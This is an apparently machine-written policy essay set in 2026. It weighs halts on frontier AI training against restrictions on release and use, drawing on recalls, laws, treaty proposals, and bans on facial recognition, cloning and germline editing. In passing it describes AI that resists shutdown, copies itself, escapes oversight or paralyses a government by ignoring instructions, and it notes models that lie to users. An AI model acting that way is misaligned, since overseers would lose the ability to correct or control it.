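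When developers need people's consent depends on which right is at stake. If people have a right not to be put at risk, developers may need consent before training, because someone might steal the trained model and use it for mass murder. If people have a right to share in decisions that reshape society, a vote before release would usually be soon enough, because a model has little effect on society until people use it.

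### The case for acting at training

The assumption that nobody steals the weights may well be false. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that decide to restrain AI in the future will still be able to do so. (He works at MIRI and is not Matthew Barnett, who warned about a permanent pause.) He lists 15 developments that could prevent this. Most, such as chip smuggling, cheaper training methods and lobbying by AI companies, are undramatic and could cause governments to lose control without any sudden takeover. He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse.

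One of those five is training a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a gigabit connection can transmit in a little over two hours. Developers also make many copies during training, because they save the weights repeatedly and spread them across many chips. A government could order a company to delete a dangerous model, but Peter Barnett says nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copy survives.

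To restrain such a model, governments would have to monitor anyone who owned even a small cluster of chips. A law that leaves training unrestricted may therefore require more surveillance than a halt. This is a strong argument for people who fear concentrated power, since they have the most reason to dislike that surveillance.

Companies can also use a new model to develop its successor before anyone outside the company knows the new model exists. Peter Barnett points out that a ban on certain work by human researchers will achieve much less if AI systems can do the research. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a government caps training at a tenth of the computing power a dangerous model needs today. Developers could train that model under the cap after about two years at the slowest of those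 rates, or after about seven months at the fastest.

A government that regrets allowing a model may also find it too valuable to withdraw. Customers build their businesses around it, investors expect a better one, and its owner can afford more lobbyists. Karpf notes that Anthropic described a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

Peter Barnett wants governments to act before they have clear evidence, because nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or which model will be too dangerous. But the actions he recommends stop short of a halt. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin exchanging information with China. These measures would have a modest cost and would preserve the option of halting,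 including for people who doubt they will ever want to use it.

His argument also assumes that companies can safely keep running today's models. Yet he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so. METR later found that AI assistance probably explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, which makes his assumption doubtful. If today's models already meet his definition, a halt on training is too late by his own standard, and governments would have to monitor how companies use the models they have.

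The danger of hidden copies also depends on the harm. One stolen copy might be enough for a terrorist or a plotter, and the mere suspicion of one could alarm a rival state. But job loss and gradual disempowerment come from open, widespread use, which inspectors can find, so the risk of theft is a poor reason to address them by stopping training rather than restricting use.

### The case for acting later

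Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it, so people should ask how to build it as well as whether to build it. His company, Anthropic, provided the best example of a developer restricting a model after training it when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Because criminals could have used the same ability, Anthropic limited access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems first.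 The programmer Simon Willison agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class in two forms. The public got Fable 5, with filters, and vetted defenders got Mythos 5, the same model with some filters removed. A halt on training would have kept the ability from defenders as well as criminals, and it would have left the OpenBSD flaw in place for someone else to find.

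However, the restricted release was voluntary, and it worked only because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and kept the weights. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to less careful developers. The arrangement also gave about 50 organizations, including several of the world's richest companies, an ability that nobody else had. That is a sensible way to protect against hackers, but it does not address concerns about concentrated power.

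Companies can inspect how a model is used while it stays on their servers. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the filters in general, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks.

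### A recall in June 2026

The US government soon tested whether it could withdraw a model that was already on sale. On June 12, three days after the launch, it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon had obtained information from Fable 5 about how to carry out a cyberattack. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it shut out everyone the same day.

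The government restored access in stages, first letting a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained restricted, as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a new filter, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says access returned the next day.

A government can therefore recall a model within hours if the developer has kept the weights private and obeys. The order also used existing export controls, so it needed no new AI law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of those controls.

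But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Anthropic still objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and the government relented in less than three weeks, once the company had changed the filters. A recall would be much harder after three years, when hospitals and banks might depend on the model. A recall would be impossible if Anthropic had published the weights.

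### What current law restricts

Lawmakers have so far mostly restricted release and use rather than training. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, regardless of the model. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans social scoring, which means treating people badly because of unrelated or disproportionate judgments about their behavior. It limits live facial recognition by police, which some American cities had already banned their own departments from using.

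A rule about training could not make these distinctions, because the same model might help a doctor detect pain and an employer detect boredom. But the Act exempts AI used solely for military or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the uses that matter most for war and for some kinds of coup.

The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and protect the model from theft, but may continue training.

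American states have concentrated on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which release rules do not cover. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats all three as transparency laws and asks for binding tests before release.

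The companies disagree about what should happen when a model fails such a test. The framework that Anthropic published with *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this approach with aircraft approval, and notes that under OpenAI's plan the evaluator could not block a release.

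These laws show that legislatures will accept rules on use and disclosure sooner than a halt, but such rules may not be enough, especially when the government is the user. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to supply the Pentagon with a model without its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A company that restricts how the state uses its model can lose the state's business, and another company may accept the state's terms.

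### Halts that begin only after a warning

A conditional halt is a compromise between stopping all training and waiting for harm. Developers may continue until a test or a regulator finds an unacceptable risk, and then they must stop.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty of this kind. It would apply to any model, civilian or military, trained with more than a set amount of compute, and would need both the United States and China as members. Government AI safety institutes would test each model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings, and accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause.

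Scholefield and colleagues don't say where the compute threshold should be. The proposals they reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10,000. A high threshold would let smaller dangerous models go untested, and a low one would overwhelm the institutes with harmless models.

Deciding what counts as a failed test is harder. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and engineers can estimate that chance from the ways pumps and valves fail. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Scholefield and colleagues concede that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the result, and that testers can't think of every dangerous ability. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can't answer questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one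 that can answer them won't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon.

Even a fairly good test would often be wrong. Suppose 10 of every 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It would stop nine dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and miss one dangerous model. About two-thirds of the pauses would be mistakes, and companies would use each one to argue for a weaker test.

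Testers would also have to measure uplift, not just ability. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about this in June. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any jailbreak, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a clear process set out in law. The June order was in effect a conditional halt on release, but no test had been published, so outsiders could not tell whether Fable 5 had failed one.

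For misuse, the trigger has to work before training ends. If Peter Barnett is right that nobody can verify deletion, a test that identifies a finished model as dangerous comes too late to remove the danger. The institutes would need to test partly trained versions often enough that a model couldn't go from harmless to dangerous between tests. They would also have to allow for capabilities users could add later by retraining the model, giving it new tools or letting it work longer on each problem. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which participants worked for eight weeks, would be too slow to repeat each time, so the institutes would have to rely on quicker and less convincing tests.

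Testing a model's abilities would reveal little about a planned coup, because plotters and a parliament might use the same model. Inspectors would have to look for hidden loyalties in the model and find out who was giving it instructions. Inspections could prevent a war only if both governments trusted the results, which is one reason Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body carry them out.

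Otto Barten (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, says that the treaty leaves out the slower harms of gradual disempowerment, mass unemployment and extreme inequality, though he calls some of these hugely important and might address them in later work. A safety institute can't find out from laboratory tests how many employers will replace their staff. A trigger based on job loss would have to use employment figures, such as a fall in hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Someone would then have to separate the effect of AI from that of a recession, and employers would already have the model by the time the figures were clear.

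## Earlier halts that rested on rights or ethics: facial recognition, cloning and germline editing

Lawmakers sometimes restrict a technology before a test fails or a disaster happens. Since the late 1990s, dozens of countries have outlawed cloning children, many have forbidden doctors to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, and about 20 American cities and counties have barred their police from using facial recognition. Supporters of these bans mostly argued that the technology violated people's rights or dignity, or that it wasn't safe enough to try on children, and they rarely claimed that it could end civilization.

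In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who studies the likely effects of AI, lists human cloning and gene editing among valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. She infers that the economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people commonly think. Her list is a good answer to the claim that restraint never happens, but its entries are only a line or two long, which is too short to show how useful each case is as a precedent. That depends on what a ban forbade and how many people wanted to break it.

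### San Francisco's ban on facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face, perhaps from a security camera, with a database of millions of others and lists the closest matches. In May 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to one to stop the city government from using it, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. The supervisors wrote that the technology would "exacerbate racial injustice and threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring" (quoted in Ellis, *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*). More accurate software would reduce the danger of wrongful arrests but make continuous monitoring easier.

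San Francisco's ordinance forbids city departments to obtain, keep or use facial recognition software, or to use information that comes from it. It doesn't apply to businesses, private individuals, the airport or the port. Researchers in the city could keep improving the technology and companies could keep selling it to other cities, so the ordinance restricted use but didn't halt development. It also changed little for the police at first, because they weren't using the technology when the supervisors banned it, as MIT Technology Review noted. By December the supervisors had to add an exception for products with built-in facial recognition, because city employees needed to use their iPhones.

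EFF, a digital-rights group, counted at least 16 more municipalities that followed within three years. By 2024 the total was 21 cities and counties, plus the state of Vermont, according to a trade association cited by MacMillan (2024) in the Washington Post. Several acted in the summer of 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and the press reported that Detroit police had arrested an innocent Black man because of a false match.

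Portland, Oregon, went further that September and also barred restaurants, shops and other businesses open to the public from using the technology. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying on the measure, the first time it had lobbied the city, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). Business groups asked for exemptions for banks, hotels and amusement parks, among others. The city allowed an exception only where another law requires a business or agency to use facial recognition.

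### How well the police complied

The Markup examined 17 bans on facial recognition and found six cities where officials said the police could still get results from other agencies or from businesses. In Pittsburgh, one of the six, council member Ricky Burgess called the bill "window dressing" because the city's police already used a state system.

San Francisco and Austin tried to prevent this by also banning information obtained from facial recognition. But MacMillan found that Austin's officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a nearby suburb. San Francisco's police reported asking other agencies for five searches, none of which produced a match. A department spokesman agreed that these requests broke the law, but the city imposed no penalty on the department.

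The advocacy group Secure Justice then sued, alleging that there had been more violations than the six the police had acknowledged by then, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

Even so, the ban probably prevented far more searches than it failed to stop. New York's police, who had no such ban, made more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. San Francisco has about a tenth of New York's population, so at the same rate its police would have made at least 500 a year. Six in about five years is a small fraction of that. San Francisco's true number may be higher, because investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it.

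### Reversals, and the position in 2026

Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and lifted the ban a year later. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the reversal and similar efforts elsewhere to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers of the technology.

According to EPIC (2022), a privacy group, New Orleans passed its ban in 2020, after the police admitted hiding their use of the technology from the city council for years. In July 2022, as violent crimes rose, the council voted 4–2 to let officers request searches when investigating them (Police Magazine, 2022). It still prohibited live scanning of crowds.

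The police used live scanning anyway. Project NOLA, a nonprofit that collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property, added live facial recognition in 2022 (NPR, 2025). It alerted officers when a camera found a match. The ACLU says the arrangement was secret for two years, contributed to dozens of arrests and broke city law. In 2025 a council member proposed making live use legal, then withdrew the proposal (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). By the end of that year officers could again watch the cameras remotely, but the alerts were still off and the 2022 rules still applied (Biometric Update, *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*).

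San Francisco's facial recognition ban is still in the city's code, but 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) argues that it is ineffective, because private surveillance has spread and voters made it easier in 2024 for the police to adopt other tools, such as drones. Secure Justice was still suing the city in July 2026.

Elsewhere campaigners are trying to extend the bans. In New York, a bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces won the support of the mayor's administration and a majority of the city council in August, according to Lane (2026), *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*. In September members of Congress reintroduced a bill to bar federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition systems and to make some grants to states depend on their adopting matching bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).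 Congress has not passed either version of the federal bill, so most American police forces remain free to use facial recognition unless a state or city forbids it.

### Cloning children

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. They had put the nuclei of adult cells into 277 eggs and got one lamb, Dolly. Within months President Clinton's bioethics commission concluded that nobody should try to create a child this way, mainly because it was unsafe. The commission recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to reconsider the ban as the science changed.

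Others wanted a permanent ban on human cloning, arguing that it offends human dignity because it treats a child as a product made to a known design. A common reply is that identical twins also share their genes, and nobody thinks this injures their dignity. But nobody picks a twin's genes after seeing how another person with the same genes turned out. Opponents also argued that cloning could harm the child, since parents might expect a clone to repeat the original person's life.

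Philosophers raised a harder objection to this last argument. The cloned child would not exist without cloning, so if its life is worth living, it is difficult to say that cloning made it worse off. Someone who accepts this objection can still oppose cloning on other grounds, such as the miscarriages and deaths that experiments would cause before one succeeded.

The Council of Europe, an organization of European states separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international ban on human cloning. Its protocol, which opened for signature in January 1998 and took effect in 2001, prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It allows no exceptions and has no expiry date. About two dozen countries have ratified it. Britain has not, but it has its own ban. In November 2001 a court ruled that existing British law didn't cover cloned embryos, and Parliament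 made reproductive cloning a crime less than three weeks later.

The United Nations failed to agree on a binding ban. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research too, and countries that permitted such research refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, which urged governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted no, although both opposed cloning babies.

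The same disagreement prevented a federal ban in the United States. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw all human cloning, but the Senate passed neither bill because some senators wouldn't ban cloning for research and others wouldn't accept a law that allowed it. The Food and Drug Administration says anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, and several states have their own bans.

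Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in the nearly 30 years since Dolly. In 2002 a company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby but never offered proof. It is hard to know how much the bans did to prevent human cloning, because there are other reasons not to attempt it. Cloning is still dangerous. When researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys from adult cells, they implanted embryos in 42 surrogate mothers and got two live births, and both infants soon died. Few people want a cloned child, and infertile couples can usually turn to IVF, a donor or adoption.

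### Editing genes that children will inherit

Gene editing in a patient's liver or blood affects only that patient. Editing an embryo, egg or sperm changes the germline, the cells that pass genes to the next generation, so later generations can inherit any mistake. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China had only guidelines on edited embryos at the time, but it made implanting one a crime in 2021.

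In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on creating babies from gene-edited embryos. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who helped pioneer the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Governments would promise not to allow any such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave about two years' notice, consulted other countries, and established that the use was medically justified and had broad support in its own society. Governments never adopted the plan together, but in 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it.

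In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organizations renewed the call for a moratorium on human germline editing and asked that it last ten years. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes Bruce Levine, a former president of one of them, who said scientists lack the tools to make such editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The organizations also said there was no compelling medical need for it. They want governments to strengthen their bans and restrict access to the necessary equipment and materials. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the statement has no legal force.

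These organizations represent companies and researchers who develop ordinary gene therapies. They would lose little from a ban on heritable editing, and they worry that a scandal would damage trust in their own field. When they reaffirmed the call in November 2025, they described heritable editing as a threat to human dignity and linked its use for enhancement to eugenics (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)).

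The US ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo depends on a paragraph of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for around a decade. The paragraph bars the FDA from considering trials that involve edited embryos, and nobody may legally start such a pregnancy without the FDA's permission. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026) that the ban has "held a line" and allowed time for debate. But it would lapse if Congress left the paragraph out of a single year's bill.

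Several startups want to pursue embryo editing. Cathy Tie closed her first embryo-editing company, Manhattan Genomics, in March 2026 and founded another, Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026)). She has suggested using state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to some unapproved treatments, to get around the federal limits (Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026)). Another entrepreneur, Max Berry, has suggested working abroad and said a well-funded team could probably achieve a pregnancy with an edited embryo within one or two years.

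The technical case for editing human embryos has improved, but not enough. CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells but not others, and doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so they can't be sure the rest are healthy. A newer method, base editing, changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. In June 2026 ISCT linked to a report that base editing in human embryos had fixed some mutations and created others.

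Most families already have an alternative to editing, because doctors can screen IVF embryos and implant one without the faulty gene. Editing would help couples who are certain to pass a disease to every embryo, but researchers estimated in 2019 that such couples account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. Berry told a meeting in Berkeley that the real use of the technology was enhancement, such as making children taller or smarter. Hurlbut fears that parents who dislike enhancement would feel obliged to choose it if other parents did. Kulveit and colleagues predict similar pressure on firms that would rather keep people in charge.

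A country can loosen a ban on heritable genetic changes without abandoning it, as Britain has done. In 2015 Parliament allowed clinics to replace an embryo's faulty mitochondria, small parts of the cell that carry their own DNA, with a donor's. A regulator has to license the clinic and approve each patient. Doctors reported the first eight births in 2025. Britain still bans other heritable changes.

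### How frontier AI differs

| | Facial recognition | Cloning a child | Germline editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial value** | Moderate | Very low | Low for disease, perhaps high for enhancement | Very high |
| **Capable actors** | Thousands of police forces and businesses | Few, and perhaps none that could do it reliably | Many laboratories, if they ignore safety | A few companies |
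| **Visibility** | Low | Low until someone announces a birth | Low until someone announces a birth | High for large training runs, low for internal use |
| **Military interest** | Some | Almost none | Little | High |
| **Substitutes** | Fingerprints, witnesses and other agencies' searches | IVF, donors and adoption | Embryo screening for most couples | Existing models, for many tasks |

Frontier AI would be easier to halt than germline editing in two respects. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a fertility clinic, and the world learned about his work only after the gene-edited twins were born. A frontier training run needs many chips and is much harder to hide, at least until better algorithms reduce the number of chips required.

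The other differences make a halt on AI harder. Companies have more money at stake in AI. Amazon spent $12,000 to oppose Portland's ban, while Anthropic has described a potential market of $30 trillion. A halt would also affect more people. Few patients lose anything because of the ban on embryo editing, but a halt on AI would deny new models to hospitals, armies and programmers everywhere. Existing models would be a partial substitute, good enough for a company that only wants to automate its paperwork but not for a general who thought a rival was secretly training something better. The bans on cloning and embryo editing never had to survive an arms race, because armies don't need cloned or edited babies.

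### Good reasons and lasting bans

The three cases are fairly strong evidence that governments may legitimately forbid a technology for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. Democratic legislatures have repeatedly passed such bans, and courts and voters have mostly accepted them. The objection that superintelligence would make human work pointless is similar in kind to the objection that cloning turns children into products.

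But these reasons had relatively little to outweigh. A city that bans facial recognition limits its own police, which takes less justification than forbidding a private company to do research. The bans on cloning and germline editing restrict private people, but few of them want to do either. An appeal to dignity that easily outweighs the wishes of a dozen couples might not outweigh a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

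Safety was also a major argument for these halts. The European protocol on cloning would stand without that argument, because it rests on dignity. The case for the ten-year moratorium on germline editing would be much weaker, since the moratorium's length comes from an estimate of how long the safety research will take. Advocates who rely on safety because everyone accepts it may lose allies once the technology is safe. A halt on AI publicly justified by the risk of misuse would have the same problem if its supporters were mainly concerned about work or self-government.

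All three cases are weaker precedents for stopping development than for banning particular uses. San Francisco did not restrict research on facial recognition, and many countries still allow scientists to edit or clone embryos that will not be implanted. Governments agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but their agreement broke down when some of them tried to extend the ban to research. A prohibition on superintelligence resembles the ban on cloning babies, because it targets a product that many people dislike. A low cap on training compute is more like the proposal to ban research as well, because it would also stop models that people want for medicine or science, so its supporters should expect their coalition to split in the same way.

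Allowing research to continue during a ban also adds to the pressure to lift it. Embryo editing has improved while nobody could legally use it, and startups now cite that progress as a reason to end the ban. If governments forbade companies to release new AI models but let them keep training, the pressure to lift the ban would grow with each unreleased model.

Bans seem to last longer when they are passed before people depend on the technology. San Francisco's police had no facial recognition to give up when the city banned it in 2019, and the ban is still law. The New Orleans police had relied on it for years before losing it, and they regained partial use within two years, when crime rose. Voters could see the crimes but not the wrongful arrests that the ban had prevented. A halt on AI could be reversed in the same way after a recession or a rival's breakthrough, especially if it depended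 on an annual vote, as the American rule on edited embryos does.

How many violations a ban can withstand also depends on its purpose. A few illegal facial recognition searches didn't lead to mass surveillance in San Francisco, and He Jiankui's experiment didn't start a trade in edited babies. Likewise, a halt on AI meant to protect jobs could survive some violations, but a single hidden model might defeat a halt meant to prevent an engineered pandemic or a coup.

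## What the written proposals need once sudden takeover is rejected

The campaigners and legislators who have drafted halts on frontier AI mostly did so because they feared losing control of it. But a law's effects depend on its text rather than its sponsors' beliefs, so a reader can set that fear aside and check which clauses are still justified.

The first deletion removes only sudden AI takeover. The second removes AI takeover at any speed by assuming that AI systems always remain under somebody's control. The other reasons for a halt remain, including gradual disempowerment by AI that obeys its owners.

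### Deleting only the suddenness

None of the proposals has to change its rules if sudden takeover is rejected, because none of the rules depends on how quickly an AI would take over. Rejecting it weakens only the argument for starting now.

Scher and colleagues, who include Peter Barnett, give much the same reasons as he does for not waiting: nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, a dangerous model is harder to police once it exists, and chips keep spreading. They add that governments may build secret data centers once they realize what superintelligence would mean.

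Only the first of these points involves surprise, and the surprise is a jump in ability rather than a sudden seizure of power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. That was about two years of ordinary progress in one step. A similar jump could make a legal project dangerous without warning, even if people then lost control of the resulting AI slowly.

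### Two bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law. In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the campaign group ControlAI, which wrote the bill, describes a national ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

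ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralize, displace, circumvent, subvert or disable the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes an almost identical definition from the bill in Parliament. Under the draft, anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life, and a company could lose 10% of its worldwide turnover. Having hoped to do good would not be a defense.

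Sobel's own reason for the bill is that nobody would control a superintelligence. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he writes that it would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He insists that it would be a danger to the country that built it, not a weapon a country could use.

The draft bill needs none of this. Suppose ministries handed tax collection, procurement and police dispatch to one AI system over fifteen years, until officials could no longer do the work without it. If the system could then paralyze the government by ignoring instructions, it would meet the bill's definition, although nothing sudden had happened. It might come to meet the definition without any change to the model, because the damage it could do would grow with the government's dependence on it.

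The draft therefore covers loss of control at any speed. But it covers only part of gradual disempowerment, because its definition applies to a single AI system. If thousands of offices and firms each used an ordinary model, people could lose their influence even though no single system could displace the state.

The ban also still has a rationale after the second deletion, because fear of a coup can replace fear of takeover. If a general had an obedient AI that could defeat the police, that AI would count as a superintelligence under the draft. The draft is fairly well suited to preventing a coup because it binds the Crown, including ministries and the armed forces. However, the home secretary would enforce it, and a government planning to seize power would be very unlikely to prosecute itself.

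An earlier proposal from Sobel depended more on takeover. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would have let ministers shut down data centers in an emergency. It defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "escape human oversight", which seems to exclude a system that stays obedient.

Misuse is a weaker reason for the British bill. The draft restricts four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it independently, with people doing little more than supplying resources or following its directions. The draft would therefore cover an agent that designed a virus by itself after one instruction, but not a chatbot that could only coach a student through the work, which is the kind of help Active Site's laboratory trial measured.

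Without the risk of sudden takeover, the ban on automated AI research is the hardest part to justify. A person could face life in prison for deliberately trying to have AI do much of this research without someone approving each important stage in advance. Someone who expects AI to obey may still worry that automated research would bring coups or layoffs sooner. But Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also slow this down and is much easier to defend than a life sentence.

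The draft has no exit clause, so the ban would last until Parliament repealed it. ControlAI's earlier plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), aimed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments built institutions that could manage it. A long fixed period makes sense if nobody knows when control will become possible. It is harder to defend as a precaution against coups, since governments could probably set up the necessary audits and shared access to models in much less than 20 years.

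The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is broader. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI, and each part needs its own premises.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a two-part definition. The first part covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

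The first half doesn't mention danger, so a perfectly obedient system would be illegal simply for being better than people at most things. Three weeks earlier, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had proposed something stricter. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That version might cover models already on sale.

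The sponsors mainly present the ban as protection against AI that people can't control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, Bernie Sanders also says that people everywhere, rather than a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs", must determine humanity's future. Neither reason quite supports a permanent ban. The first justifies a ban only until researchers can reliably control a superintelligence, and the second only until the public agrees to one being built, which is one of the conditions in the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

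Gradual disempowerment justifies the permanent ban better than the takeover argument its sponsors rely on, though the announcement hardly mentions it. People could lose their work and influence to machines that outperform them, even safe ones, and engineers can't remove that objection by making AI obedient. In practice, though, "permanent" only means that the ban would stay in force until a later Congress repealed it.

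The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators. The case for this clause does not depend on a takeover either, and the clause would cover the chatbot that coaches a student, which the British draft does not.

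Taken literally, the clause would also ban some of today's models. Anthropic judged that its September model could help people make known weapons, and some models lie to their users. The clause could therefore do more against misuse than a halt on training would. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably expects regulators to apply the clause more narrowly.

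### Pauses that end when a condition is met

The temporary part of the American bill would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model.

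This pause needs two fairly modest premises, that advanced AI is dangerous enough for companies to need a regulator's approval and that they shouldn't carry on without it in the meantime. The risk of misuse can support both. The sponsors point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or pause development under certain conditions if their safeguards prove inadequate. Casar calls AI less regulated than the average food truck, and says that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

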